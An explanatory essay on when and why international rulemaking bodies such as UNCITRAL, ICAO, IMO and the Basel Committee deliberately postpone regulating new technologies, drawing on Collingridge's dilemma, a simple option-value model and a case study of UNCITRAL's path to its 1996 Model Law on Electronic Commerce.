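# When International Rulemaking Bodies Deliberately Wait and Watch Fast-Moving Technologies

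## Who writes international rules, and what counts as waiting

International rules on technology come from standing bodies in which governments, or authorities that answer to governments, agree on common texts. Because there is no world legislature, each body covers its own field, such as aviation, banking or trade contracts, and has its own members and decision process. New technologies often reach these bodies early, and members must decide when to write a rule as well as what it should say. Quite often they hold off and instead ask for a study, promise one another to leave policy unchanged for a year or two, or issue non-binding advice. *Deliberate waiting* means that a body with the power to make rules considers doing so, decides not to for now, and keeps some way of following developments.

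To outsiders, a body that deliberately waits looks much like one that has no power to act or one whose members are deadlocked. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what each body could have done and how.

### Four kinds of body

A treaty body is a conference or organisation set up under a treaty to run and develop that treaty. A typical example is the Conference of the Parties to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty on protecting living nature. Every state that has joined the convention has a seat and a vote in the conference, which ordinarily meets every two years. The conference can adopt protocols (further treaties under the convention), amend the convention and add technical annexes. A scientific committee of government experts, open to all parties, advises it.

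The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity have not agreed on a voting rule for decisions of substance. The paragraph in their *Rules of Procedure* that would allow a two-thirds vote once efforts at consensus had failed is still in square brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed. The parties must adopt their procedural rules by consensus, meaning that no party formally objects, so a single objector can keep the brackets in place. In practice, the conference of the parties takes its decisions of substance by consensus too. Amendments to the convention are an exception, because the treaty itself allows a two-thirds vote on them as a last resort. The parties to the Minamata Convention, a treaty on mercury, could not agree on voting rules either and decide everything by consensus, according to SPREP's *Minamata Convention on Mercury*, a factsheet from the Pacific islands'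 environment agency.

Specialised agencies are permanent organisations, linked to the United Nations, that each look after one technical field. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has 193 member states, but a Council of 36 of them adopts its standards. The aviation treaty signed at Chicago in 1944 (United Nations Treaty Series, 1948) requires a two-thirds vote of the Council, currently 24 votes, to adopt a standard. The standard then goes to all member states and takes effect, normally within three months, unless a majority of them register disapproval. A state can still depart from it but must notify ICAO of the difference immediately. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, a paper for its assembly, notes that this duty does not apply to the softer "recommended practices". Panama signed the treaty with a statement that it took the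 technical annexes to be recommendations only.

Members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a similar device for shipping because governments were slow to accept treaty amendments. An amendment used to take effect only after a large share of a treaty's members, usually two-thirds, had accepted it. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea received enough acceptances to enter into force. Under the newer procedure, "tacit acceptance", an amendment to most of the technical parts of the 1974 safety treaty enters into force on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of governments, or from governments whose ships make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Amendments now generally take 18 to 24 months to come into force. New treaties still need ratification.

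A harmonisation commission drafts common legal texts for states to adopt at home. The leading one is UNCITRAL, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, which works on the law between private parties in cross-border deals and leaves tariffs and trade disputes between states to others. According to UNCITRAL, the UN General Assembly elects the commission's members, now 70 states, for six-year terms. Other states and interested organisations attend as observers. Consensus has a looser meaning here than in many conferences. In a guide to its working methods, UNCITRAL (2007) says it tries to meet every concern that participants raise but does not let any one state veto the prevailing view of the meeting.

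The last kind, standard-setters, bring together national authorities. Their standards are not legally binding, but members expect one another to adopt them. The best known is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which has 45 member institutions, all central banks or bank supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page from Poland's financial supervisor, KNF. Heads of supervision or deputy governors typically represent the members, and they decide by consensus. Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, their decisions have no legal force, but members commit to putting the standards into domestic rules by a deadline the committee sets.

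The World Trade Organization, which is outside the United Nations, is closest to a treaty body because its members act together as the parties to a set of trade agreements.

### What the bodies can produce

| Instrument | Who makes it | How it takes effect | What it binds a state to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention or protocol | Treaty bodies, IMO, UNCITRAL with the General Assembly | States ratify one by one, and it starts after a set number: 30 for the biodiversity convention, 3 for UNCITRAL's 2005 convention on electronic communications | Its full terms, once the state has ratified |
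| Technical annex or amendment | ICAO, IMO, the biodiversity conference | By lapse of time, unless enough states object; for a biodiversity annex, a state that objects within a year stays outside it | Its terms, though ICAO members may notify differences |
| Model law | UNCITRAL | A national parliament enacts it, with changes if it likes | Nothing until then |
| Legislative guide | UNCITRAL | Lawmakers consult it when they draft | Nothing |
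| Banking standard | Basel Committee | Each authority writes it into domestic rules | Nothing in law, but members have promised to adopt it |

Lawyers call the kind of guidance in the lower rows soft law, and it is easy to underrate. Jurisdictions with no seat on the Basel Committee have widely adopted its standards, according to the chapter *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*. More than 100 states have adopted UNCITRAL's texts on electronic commerce, most of which are model laws. The amendments to the 1960 shipping treaty were a formally stronger kind of instrument, but they never took effect. So a body that issues guidance instead of a treaty may be waiting, or it may have chosen guidance because it works.

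### From proposal to national law

A rule begins as a proposal. At UNCITRAL, the idea may come from a government, another organisation, a conference or existing work. Delegates drafting a text on electronic commerce, for example, saw the need for one on electronic signatures. Aviation proposals come from accident investigators, regional bodies, states and industry, according to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*. In the biodiversity conference, a proposal is an agenda item, which the parties may defer or delete when they adopt the agenda. Any item they do not finish passes automatically to the next meeting, so a subject can stay on the agenda for years without any decision about it.

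The next step is study, usually by the secretariat, the body's permanent staff. UNCITRAL's staff write reports on subjects that the commission might take up later, often with help from outside lawyers, bankers or judges. Under the Chicago treaty, ICAO's Council must adopt standards, while research and study are optional. The treaty sets no timetable, however, for adopting standards for any new technology.

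The most important step for waiting is the mandate, the decision to put a topic on the work programme and assign it to a drafting group. Until then, members have committed only to reading about the topic. When choosing topics, UNCITRAL weighs their global significance, their interest to developing countries, and changes in technology and commercial practice. At ICAO, the secretariat, an expert commission and the Council all review a new item before it joins the work programme.

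An international body can give a mandate before state practice has built up. The statute of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, separates codification, which puts into precise form rules that states already follow widely, from "progressive development", which covers subjects where practice is still thin. The commission was set up to do both, and its *About the Commission* explains that its work on a topic usually mixes them. UNCITRAL goes further with what it calls "preventive" harmonisation, drafting common principles before national laws have had time to diverge, mostly for new technology and new business practices. Thin practice may be a good reason to hold off, but it is not a legal bar, so a body that cites it is still choosing to wait.

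Drafting can take a couple of years or many more. A UNCITRAL working group, which includes all member states, meets once or twice a year and works largely without intervention from the commission. At ICAO, an expert group sends a draft to the air navigation commission, which sends it to states and industry for comment, reviews it again and passes it to the Council. The draft typically reaches the Council about two years after the first proposal. The Basel Committee must put every draft standard out for public comment, normally for 90 days. A body can also pause at this stage by choosing a less ambitious text. UNCITRAL suggests issuing recommendations instead of a uniform text when, for example, governments are not yet ready to agree on a single solution.

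Adoption fixes the text of a rule. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, defines it in a glossary as the formal act that establishes a treaty's form and content. UNCITRAL can adopt a model law at its own annual session, but a draft convention has to go on to the General Assembly or a diplomatic conference. Governments then sign and ratify conventions, change their own laws, and enforce the rules. IMO, for example, has no power to enforce its conventions. Individual states can take a long time over these steps, but the rule already exists by then. The stranded shipping amendments are a case of slow ratification by states, not of IMO waiting to see how things turned out.

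### A test for deliberate waiting

A body counts as deliberately waiting if it had legal authority over the subject (competence), its members considered making rules, and they chose to follow developments for the time being, with somebody responsible for reporting back. These conditions can usually be checked against a founding treaty, a meeting report, and a decision that names a group and a date, respectively.

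Many bodies that appear to be waiting lack the authority to act. *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (Wilson and Baum, 2013) reviews the UN bodies that might start a treaty on dangerous new technologies and repeatedly finds limits in their mandates. It places artificial intelligence and geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) outside the World Health Organization's public health remit, and says that an engineered virus or artificial intelligence seems to fall outside the UN Environment Programme's. If this is right, neither organisation's silence on a general AI treaty was a decision to wait. Mandates do change, though, and a health agency can still wait on the medical part of a subject. Members can also dispute a body's authority directly. In the biodiversity conference, members must vote on a motion challenging the conference's authority over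 a matter before they can discuss the matter.

Refusal is the easiest to recognise, if the record is good. The members consider a subject, decide that they should not regulate it, and drop it. UNCITRAL put intellectual property on its first list of subjects in 1968 and then left it to WIPO. Insurance and agency (the law on acting for somebody else) were on the same list, and the commission had still not taken them up by 2007. This delay counts as waiting only if somebody was following those subjects with a view to returning to them; otherwise the commission had shelved them.

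Deadlock is much harder to distinguish from deliberate waiting. Deadlocked members want rules but cannot agree on them, and their meetings often end by commissioning another study because that is the one thing nobody objects to. On paper, the two look identical. The biodiversity conference's voting rule is a pure case of deadlock, though most cases are less clear. The parties wanted a rule and drafted it but could not agree, so it remains in brackets, and nobody claims that they are gathering evidence.

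A body's decision rule can help distinguish deliberate waiting from deadlock. When UNCITRAL leaves a topic alone, it is fair to infer that the prevailing view was that doing so was acceptable, since no single state can veto a decision. In a conference that requires strict consensus, one party may have been enough to block action. ICAO's Council falls in between, because 13 of its 36 members can block a standard. If a concrete proposal had broad support and still failed, deadlock is the better description, whatever wording the final decision used.

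Even so, the test classifies decisions, not motives. At the same meeting, some delegations may sincerely want more evidence while others ask for it because they never want a rule. A body can also move from one condition to another. UNCITRAL at first thought national insolvency law and secured lending (loans backed by property) were unlikely to yield an agreed text. It took them up later, when trade practice had changed and its work on related topics had succeeded. The original decision was a forecast of deadlock. Whether it also counts as waiting depends on how closely the commission followed the subjects in the meantime, and reasonable people could disagree.

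### The forms that waiting takes

Where the test is met, the following-along takes one of five recognisable forms.

- **Study**: staff or experts research the technology and its legal problems and report to the members, as UNCITRAL's secretariat did for electronic commerce and has done more recently in a taxonomy of legal issues in the digital economy, artificial intelligence included, which eTrade for all's *UNCITRAL* describes as a guide for future proposals.
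- **Standstill**: members promise for a limited time not to change their policy while they examine the question, as the members of the World Trade Organization did with customs duties on electronic transmissions.
- **Guidance or trial code**: the body issues a non-binding text for states and industry to use and report on before it writes a binding one, which is roughly how aviation and shipping approached drones and autonomous ships.
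- **Indicators**: the body agrees on things to measure, such as the size of cryptocurrency markets and their links to banks, and watches for a change large enough to call for rules.
- **Horizon scanning**: the body runs a regular, organised search for new technical developments that may need rules, as the parties to the biodiversity treaties set out to do for synthetic biology, the engineering of living things.

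Prolonged talks are a disputed sixth case. Governments discussed autonomous weapons for years before any drafting began. The forum had competence and plainly considered rules, so the talks meet the first two parts of the test. The third part is disputed because some governments wanted a treaty almost from the start and saw the talks as deadlocked.

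## Why a rulemaking body might wait

A delegate who says it is too early to regulate may mean that nobody can yet foresee the technology's effects, or that states have done too little so far for a common rule to build on. Both arguments have a classic statement, and economists have since worked out when such arguments justify delay.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them while they can still change the technology, which is seldom the case. Genus and Stirling quote his summary in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: in the early stages "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences", and by the time these are apparent "control has become costly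 and slow".

Collingridge's main example was the motor car. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his argument that in 1908 the design and use of cars would have been easy to change, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the effects are obvious, but the car is very hard to change because it is entrenched, meaning that other technologies have come to depend on it and would have to be altered too. Collingridge thought that competition made entrenchment worse, because rivals put their effort into improving the established design and stop looking for alternatives. He thought the same of expert advice, which large organisations commission and which tends to be too optimistic about what they have already built.

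Collingridge thought that predicting a new technology's effects was hopeless, so he advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible, rather than always acting early or always waiting. If such a decision is wrong, people can find out quickly and cheaply and correct it at little expense. Where nobody knows what a remedy would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them loses less. He also wanted society to keep several technical options available, and he favoured many small units over a few huge ones. His examples of what to avoid included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle, which all had long lead times and required heavy spending on specialised equipment.

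Treaties take years to make and can be even harder to amend. Some amendments to shipping treaties, for example, never entered into force. A study or a trial code is easy to drop, so Collingridge's advice gives a body that is unsure what rules to make good reason to start with one of those.

Croy objects that the advice requires the foresight Collingridge said people could not have. Correctability costs money, and nobody in 1908 could have estimated the price of monitoring cars for air pollution, because nobody knew that air pollution would be the problem. A developer that ignorant cannot tell which path is the most correctable or how much correctability is worth paying for, and might as well choose at random. The mistakes that correctability guards against may also turn out to be trivial. Croy thinks that with most technologies, people are somewhere between total ignorance and hindsight.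 Forecasting the effects of the electric car in 1990 was much easier than forecasting those of the car in 1908. If he is right, "we cannot know yet" is seldom a sufficient reason to wait, and members can reasonably ask what a year or two of watching would add to what they can already predict.

### Waiting for state practice

Lawyers judge whether it is too early to make rules by what states have already done. The International Law Commission distinguishes codification from progressive development on this basis. Article 15 of the UN General Assembly's *Statute of the International Law Commission* reserves codification for fields that already have "extensive State practice, precedent and doctrine".

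The idea that a subject must ripen makes some sense. When many states have dealt with a problem for years, drafters can see which rules work, and governments will more readily accept a text close to what they already do. Drafters who start earlier must guess which rules will work and which ones governments will accept.

The statute gave codification and progressive development different procedures. According to Wood (2020), in *The UN International Law Commission and Customary International Law*, the commission could take up codification on its own initiative, while proposals for progressive development were to come from the General Assembly. Subjects with little practice behind them would thus normally need a request from governments. Wood, a member of the commission, recounts that it gave up the separate procedures early on. In 1956, after its work on the law of the sea, it reported that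 it had tried to sort its draft articles into the two categories but had abandoned the attempt. Hersch Lauterpacht, a member in the 1950s, thought the definition of codification far too narrow. He argued that if it covered only rules that states had already settled, there was very little to codify. In the typical case, practice exists but states disagree, or the practice itself ought to change.

Ripeness remained a criterion for choosing topics. The International Law Commission's *Report of the Planning Group* (2011) repeats criteria from 1997, under which a topic should meet the needs of states, be concrete and feasible, and be "sufficiently advanced in stage in terms of State practice". The commission may also consider new developments and pressing international concerns. The report lists four topics left over from earlier terms, including the protection of personal data that crosses borders.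 Listing a topic is weak evidence of deliberate waiting, because it does not make anyone responsible for following the subject and reporting back.

The ripeness criterion can also become circular for a fast-moving technology. Governments may delay legislation because they expect an international rule, while the international body waits for them to legislate. If governments do legislate, their laws may diverge, and each state with a new law then has something to defend. UNCITRAL's preventive harmonisation is based on this reasoning. Early practice can also mislead, because a state that has not regulated a technology in its first few years may have judged it harmless or may not have considered it yet.

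### The option value of waiting

Economists treat the choice as an investment problem. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop wild land when nobody is sure how much people will come to value it untouched. Because preserved land can still be developed later but lost wilderness cannot be restored, people who expect to learn more should assign preservation some extra value now, even if they are indifferent to risk. The OECD defines this extra value, called "quasi-option value", as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only where there is uncertainty, something irreversible and a real chance of learning.

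Parisi, Fon and Ghei applied the argument to law in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (2001; published in a journal in 2004). Lawmakers spend resources now, which they cannot recover if the rule fails, in the hope of later benefits whose size they do not know. They can usually postpone the decision, but they forgo the rule's benefits while they wait. In *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, Fagan and Khan list the conditions under which this model favours delay: the resources spent on lawmaking cannot be recovered, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule will be worth more later, and its short-term benefits are small. Parisi and colleagues also extended the model to lawmakers who learn by putting the rule into force, which gives them a reason to act sooner.

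In Arrow and Fisher's own example of option value, the irreversible step was the development, and they conclude in their abstract that an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity. People who invoke option value in favour of waiting sometimes overlook this. "Keeping our options open" could mean not committing to a treaty or not letting the technology spread, so members who want to use the argument have to say which would be harder to undo.

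### A two-period model

The two can be compared with a small model. Suppose a body can write a rule now at cost C, or watch for one period and write it afterwards at cost C′. Both costs include negotiation, compliance and any useful activity the rule prevents. The technology is harmful with probability p. If it is harmful and nobody regulates it, the total harm is H, of which d occurs during the watching period. The model assumes that watching reveals whether the technology is harmful and that a rule stops all later harm.

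Acting now costs C whatever the truth turns out to be. Waiting costs nothing if the technology is harmless. If it is harmful, the body has already suffered d, and then chooses the cheaper of writing the rule and putting up with the remaining harm. Waiting is therefore better when

p × (d + the smaller of C′ and H−d) < C

Suppose C is 40, H is 100 and d is 20. If a later rule also costs 40, a harmful technology costs the waiting body a total of 60, so waiting is better as long as p is below two thirds. If p is one half, waiting costs 30 on average, compared with 40 for acting now. The difference of 10 is the option value of waiting, net of the early harm. Half the time the body avoids the cost of 40 for an unneeded rule, which saves 20 on average, and half the time it suffers early harm of 20, which adds 10 on average.

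Now suppose entrenchment raises C′ to 80. If the technology is harmful, the waiting body then loses 100, so waiting is better only while p is below 0.4. With these numbers, entrenchment cannot push the threshold any lower, because a late rule already costs as much as the harm it would prevent, and the body would not adopt one that cost more.

Early rules can also go wrong. Chesterman's essay on global AI governance, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), gives the example of a 1984 US computer crime act that, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse. Assume an early rule has a 50% chance of needing a rewrite that costs 20, while a later rule, written with better knowledge, needs none. Acting now then costs 50 on average, and the two thresholds rise to 0.83 and 0.5.

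| Case | Waiting wins while p is below | The same, if an early rule may misfire |
|---|---|---|
| A later rule costs the same (C′ = 40, d = 20) | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Entrenchment doubles its cost (C′ = 80, d = 20) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Little harm while watching (C′ = 40, d = 5) | 0.89 | Waiting always wins |
| Most of the harm comes early (C′ = 40, d = 60) | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Heavy early harm weakens the case for waiting as much as a doubling in the price of the rule. Members who agree about how dangerous a technology is may still disagree about waiting, because they expect the harm to come at different speeds.

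The model also shows why it matters that someone monitors the technology while the body waits. Suppose that p is 0.5, a later rule costs 40, and the body learns nothing during the first period. Early harm has cost an average of 10, and the body faces the same choice as before, with an expected cost of 40 whether it regulates or not. Waiting therefore has an expected total cost of 50, compared with 40 for acting at the start.

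Advocates of early action often cite the years it takes to draft and ratify a treaty. In the model, a body faces that delay whether it starts now or watches first. Suppose drafting takes as long as watching, and a harmful technology does 20 units of harm in each period. The technology does 20 units of harm before the rule takes effect if the body starts now, and 40 if it watches first. Watching still adds 20 units, so the threshold is still two thirds. Long drafting times favour an early start if harm grows in the meantime. If the technology does 40 units of harm in the second period instead of 20, the threshold drops to one half.

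This disadvantage arises only if the body cannot draft while it watches. Suppose the rule costs 40, of which 10 is for preparing the text, and the body pays the other 30 only if the technology proves harmful. Drafting while watching is then better than committing immediately whenever p is below 1, because the rule is ready at the same time either way and the body can still drop it. Drafting early is politically difficult, however, because members have to fund a text they may never adopt, and those who fear the rule may suspect that a finished draft will attract supporters.

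### Precaution and irreversible harm

The best-known reply to the case for waiting is the precautionary principle, which governments wrote into the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under Principle 15, when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The declaration is not binding, and lawyers disagree about how far the principle has become law. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) acknowledge that its exact legal scope is disputed, but argue that it is a general principle of international law and obliges states to regulate artificial intelligence.

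Principle 15 rules out uncertainty alone as a ground for delay. It applies only to cost-effective measures, so a body can respect the principle and still conclude that a particular rule is not yet worth its cost. In the model, the principle has most force where harm arrives all at once. If a body could get proof of the danger only from the disaster itself, d equals H, and waiting is better only while p is below C divided by H, which is 4% when C is 40 and H is 1,000. But the argument needs a believable estimate of H, because a large enough figure would justify a rule against almost anything.

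Fagan and Khan consider a milder version, in which a crisis becomes more likely as time passes. In their model, lawmakers save money by postponing the cost of a preventive rule but risk the crisis coming first. If citizens expect sea walls and evacuation routes soon, they have reason to take precautions that make the scheme work better, which they lack if they expect it only after the flood. The best date for the rule is therefore earlier than it would be if nobody reacted to it.

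### Who gains from delay

Companies and governments with a stake in a technology can use a period of study to make the technology harder to change. *When to Step in*, an article from Bocconi University about a study by the economists Marco Ottaviani and Abraham Wickelgren, gives the example of merged companies that integrate their platforms to make a later separation more difficult. In the model, this means that the people whom the body might regulate partly control C′. The two economists favour acting beforehand where uncertainty and the cost of reversal are both high, as they think is the case in digital markets. They see more merit in stepping in later where the cost of reversal is low and regulators can learn from what happens. The threat of later intervention can make companies behave better, though it may also deter useful projects.

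Companies can benefit from delay without openly opposing regulation. Chesterman observes that technology companies have come to accept regulation in theory while opposing any specific proposal in practice. Another round of study is ideal for such a company. Not every request for evidence is a pretext, but members have reason to ask what a study would have to find for them to start drafting rules. Calls for early rules deserve the same suspicion, because established firms sometimes welcome rules that newcomers find harder to meet.

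### Rules that do not name the technology

Drafters can sometimes avoid choosing between regulating too early and too late by writing a technology-neutral rule. A limit on exhaust emissions, for instance, applies to any engine, including ones not yet invented. UNCITRAL used a version of this idea, functional equivalence, in its texts on electronic commerce. Chesterman notes that maritime law, by contrast, long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, so states have to amend it before it can cover crewless ships.

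*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that a new technology can pose familiar dangers, contrary to what Collingridge seems to have assumed. A new factory process still uses energy and emits substances whose behaviour chemists understand, so regulators can often control the risk without understanding much about the process. According to the article, most of the big successes in environmental, health and safety regulation over the past forty years involved familiar risks. Regulators often acted late, for example when millions of polluting cars were already on the road, but they did eventually bring the risks under control. The article counts this as success only where the environment can tolerate the delay.

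It also finds that regulators have had the most trouble with risks that work through a newly discovered mechanism, risks that depend heavily on how people and governments respond to an innovation, and technologies that amount to broad, loosely defined capabilities. Neutral drafting is harder in these cases because drafters know least about which effects to name. They can use broader wording, but someone else must then decide what it means. As Fon and Parisi point out in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, drafters of harmonised law have to choose how much detail to give judges. Judges and officials in many countries interpret international texts, so a vague rule, though it may last longer, may mean something different in each country.

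Planning to revise an early rule also makes it less risky. Fagan and Khan report that much of the literature on legal timing favors temporary or phased-in laws, because lawmakers can use what they learn from the first version to write the next. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, likewise read Collingridge as supporting early rules with room to adapt. Either approach makes a mistaken rule less harmful, which lowers the threshold below which waiting is better. How well this works internationally depends on the body, since a technical annex that changes by lapse of time is much easier to revise than a convention that every party must ratify again.

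### What the model leaves out

The formula's most obvious weakness is that a body has to estimate p, d and C′ when it knows least about them. Croy raises the same objection to Collingridge. The formula can still show which of these estimates a disagreement depends on.

The model also includes the effects of waiting only on the victims of early harm, though waiting may affect investors too. *Legal Institutions, Innovation and Growth*, by Anderlini, Felli and colleagues, compares a legal system that fixes its rules in advance with one that sets them after seeing the technology. The flexible system does better at intermediate stages of technological development, when the law needs to change, but the rigid one does better early on, when lawmakers' inability to commit themselves does the most damage. This supports early certainty, which need not mean early restriction. A standstill offers some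 certainty without a permanent rule.

The model's largest omission is bargaining. It has a single decision-maker who bears every cost and harm, whereas an international body has dozens of members who would each enter different figures into it. A state whose companies lead in the technology may bear much of C, while a state that only imports the product may bear much of H. Under consensus, the member with the strongest reasons to wait can hold back all the others, so the body may go on waiting when the total costs and benefits favour a rule, which the states that want the rule would see as deadlock.

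States' positions also shift while they wait. Before anyone knows which countries will dominate a technology, most governments can imagine needing protection from the leaders, and they may accept a rule that would bind whichever countries lead. Once the leaders know who they are, they have less reason to agree. Stronger states that expect to pull further ahead therefore gain by postponing, and weaker ones do better to settle early. In a negotiation, new information can destroy a bargain that was possible under uncertainty, whereas in the model it can only help. It can also make a bargain possible if the harm turns out to fall on the leaders as well.

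## How UNCITRAL studied electronic commerce before legislating

UNCITRAL made the legal effects of computers a priority topic in 1984 and adopted its Model Law on Electronic Commerce on 12 June 1996. For the first eight of those years, it drafted no general law on the subject. Its secretariat questioned governments, wrote reports and followed the work of other organisations, and every year or two the members decided whether they knew enough to go further.

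In 1982 a working party on trade paperwork under the UN Economic Commission for Europe backed a report calling for urgent international rules on the legal acceptance of trade data sent by telecommunications. The working party saw UNCITRAL as the natural forum. The UNCITRAL secretariat's *Legal implications of automatic data processing* (1986) calls UNCITRAL's 1984 decision to take up the subject "a direct consequence" of that report.

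### The 1985 recommendation

UNCITRAL's members had separately requested a report on the legal value of computer records. To prepare it, the secretariat sent governments a questionnaire about computer data as evidence in court, while the Customs Co-operation Council, an intergovernmental body for customs services, asked its own members about electronic customs declarations. The secretariat published the findings in *Legal Value of Computer Records* (1985).

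Countries handled evidence in roughly three ways. In many, the parties to a lawsuit could submit anything relevant and the court decided how far to trust it. Others had a closed list of acceptable evidence, which generally left out computer records, though some of them did not apply the list to commercial disputes. Common-law countries barred hearsay, or second-hand evidence, but made an exception for business records. In practice, almost every country that replied could accept computer records in court.

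The staff therefore advised against unifying the rules of evidence. Such rules are closely tied to the way each country's courts work, so no single approach would suit them all. Countries had also always had very different rules about paper evidence, without noticeable harm to trade. UNCITRAL's *Recommendation on the Legal Value of Computer Records* (1985) adopted the second argument and found "no need for a unification of the rules of evidence". The members refused to legislate on this point because they thought the problem too small to need a common rule. The staff did caution that many people felt unsure about the law, and that this uncertainty could itself discourage computer-based trade, whether or not it was justified.

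Laws that required paper or a signature were a more serious obstacle. A judge who distrusts a computer record can give it less weight, but if the law requires a contract to be in writing, an electronic one may be void. An exporter might have to prepare over 100 documents for a single shipment. Norway's accounting act required companies to keep their books bound or stitched, with numbered pages, and the government had to issue special regulations before companies could use computers instead. No country that replied accepted a wide range of computer-readable documents from businesses.

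The members did want these requirements to change, but they left that to each government. They recommended that governments review their rules on writing, signatures and official filings, with the aim of allowing electronic versions "where appropriate". The UN General Assembly endorsed the recommendation in December 1985.

The recommendation achieved little. Six years later, in UNCITRAL's *Electronic data interchange* (1991), the secretariat reported a general feeling that national laws had hardly changed. A Norwegian committee on trade procedures suggested in a letter that this was because the recommendation told governments to update their laws but "does not give any indication of how it could be done".

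### Interchange agreements

Companies using electronic data interchange (EDI) set their own legal terms without waiting for their governments. In EDI, one company's computer sends a message, such as a purchase order, in a standard format directly to another's. Before starting, the companies usually signed a paper contract, called an interchange agreement, that set the legal terms for exchanging messages. The secretariat compared 12 model agreements and sets of guidelines for its 1991 report. Seven were for use within one country, including models from the American Bar Association and from EDI associations in Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

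The model agreements had two main ways around the paper rules. The companies could agree to treat a properly sent message as a signed, written original, or each could promise not to challenge a deal because it was made electronically. The American model used both. Most models also required each company to log every message, and several made the log acceptable as evidence between the companies. Under a draft European model, a contract was formed when the acceptance became available to the recipient's computer system, which settled a question on which national laws differed.

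The International Maritime Committee, a private association of maritime lawyers, took on the harder problem of replacing the bill of lading with electronic messages. A carrier issues this paper when it loads cargo, and whoever holds it can claim the goods, so traders can sell cargo at sea by passing on the bill. Under the committee's 1990 rules, the carrier gave the holder a secret code instead of a paper bill. When the holder sold the cargo, the carrier cancelled the code and issued a new one to the buyer.

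These arrangements worked best between regular partners. A contract cannot bind outsiders, such as a tax office or a later buyer of the cargo, and it cannot override mandatory legal rules. Lawyers in at least one country doubted that two companies could validly set their own definition of "original" by contract. The secretariat also found that the model agreements were often incomplete, incompatible with one another and too dependent on local law for international use. American and French studies warned that a strong company might use an agreement to impose its terms on a weaker one.

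### The decision to draft

UNCITRAL's members received reports on other organisations' work in 1986 and 1987. In 1988 they discussed a proposal on forming contracts electronically and requested a preliminary study, which they received in 1990. They then asked for the report on interchange agreements so that they could decide what to do.

The studies had trouble finding evidence to settle the matter. Very few disputes over electronic messages had reached the courts, partly because regular trading partners preferred not to sue each other. A 1990 study for the French government nevertheless recommended leaving the law of evidence alone until lawyers knew more about how courts would treat such messages and international organisations had shown what they intended to do. UNCITRAL, meanwhile, was watching national and regional bodies. The ripeness criterion can lead lawmakers to wait for one another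 in this way.

UNCITRAL's *Provisional Agenda* (1991) reports wide support for preparing a general framework of legal principles for EDI, but disagreement about a worldwide standard interchange agreement. Some members wanted to start on the agreement at once because no other global law-making body was preparing one. The prevailing view was that this would be "premature" and that UNCITRAL should first monitor the work of the European Communities and the Economic Commission for Europe. No single state has a veto in UNCITRAL, so the members chose to wait. The delay did little harm, since the European Commission published a model agreement in 1994 and the Economic Commission for Europe followed in 1995.

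Early in 1992, an UNCITRAL working group spent a session on the legal issues of electronic commerce and recommended uniform rules. The commission gave the group a mandate to draft them that year. The group finished a draft in four sessions. The commission began adopting the articles in 1995, ran out of time, and finished in 1996.

The drafters gave two main reasons for writing a model law. Governments had largely ignored the 1985 recommendation, and contracts could not remove obstacles that came from mandatory law or bind third parties. UNCITRAL had learned this by trying a milder remedy, the recommendation, and by watching traders try contracts. The growing use of EDI made both reasons more pressing. The history of the project in the United Nations guide to the model law mentions no scandal, crisis or technical breakthrough. A United Nations record shows that Chile's delegate remarked in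 the General Assembly's legal committee in 1992 that law usually lags behind society but that here it was keeping pace with trade.

### Functional equivalence

The central idea of the 1996 law is functional equivalence. Its drafters asked what purpose a paper requirement serves, and allowed an electronic message to satisfy the requirement if it serves the same purpose.

During the years of study, UNCITRAL's other texts came to depend less on particular machines. The 1980 convention on international sales adds only telegrams and telex to the meaning of "writing". The 1985 model law on arbitration accepts those and other telecommunications that provide a record of the agreement. By early 1986 a working group on transport terminals was using a broader formula that covered any form that preserves a record of the information.

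For the 1996 Model Law, the drafters listed 11 reasons why national laws require writing. These include proving that the parties meant to bind themselves, making them aware of what they are signing, and giving tax inspectors something to check. Requiring an electronic message to serve all 11 purposes would hold it to a stricter test than paper, because some countries count even a pencilled note or a forged letter as writing. The drafters therefore kept only the most basic purpose, letting people read the information again. Under Article 6, a message counts as writing if its information is "accessible so as to be usable for subsequent reference". The drafters considered requiring messages to be durable but thought this too strict.

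The drafters kept two purposes of a signature, identifying a person and confirming that the person approves the content. Article 7 accepts any method that does both and is reliable enough for the purpose of the message. The guide lists factors a court might weigh, including the value of the deal, the custom of the trade and the cost of better methods. The drafters deliberately named no approved technique, because that could have tied the law to the technology of the day.

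"Original" was the most awkward term. If an original is the medium on which information was first recorded, the recipient of an electronic message never has one. But buyers and banks ask for original documents, such as weight certificates, because alterations are easier to spot on them than on copies. Article 8 therefore requires reliable assurance that the information has remained complete and unaltered since its author first produced it in final form. Necessary additions, such as an endorsement, do not count as alterations.

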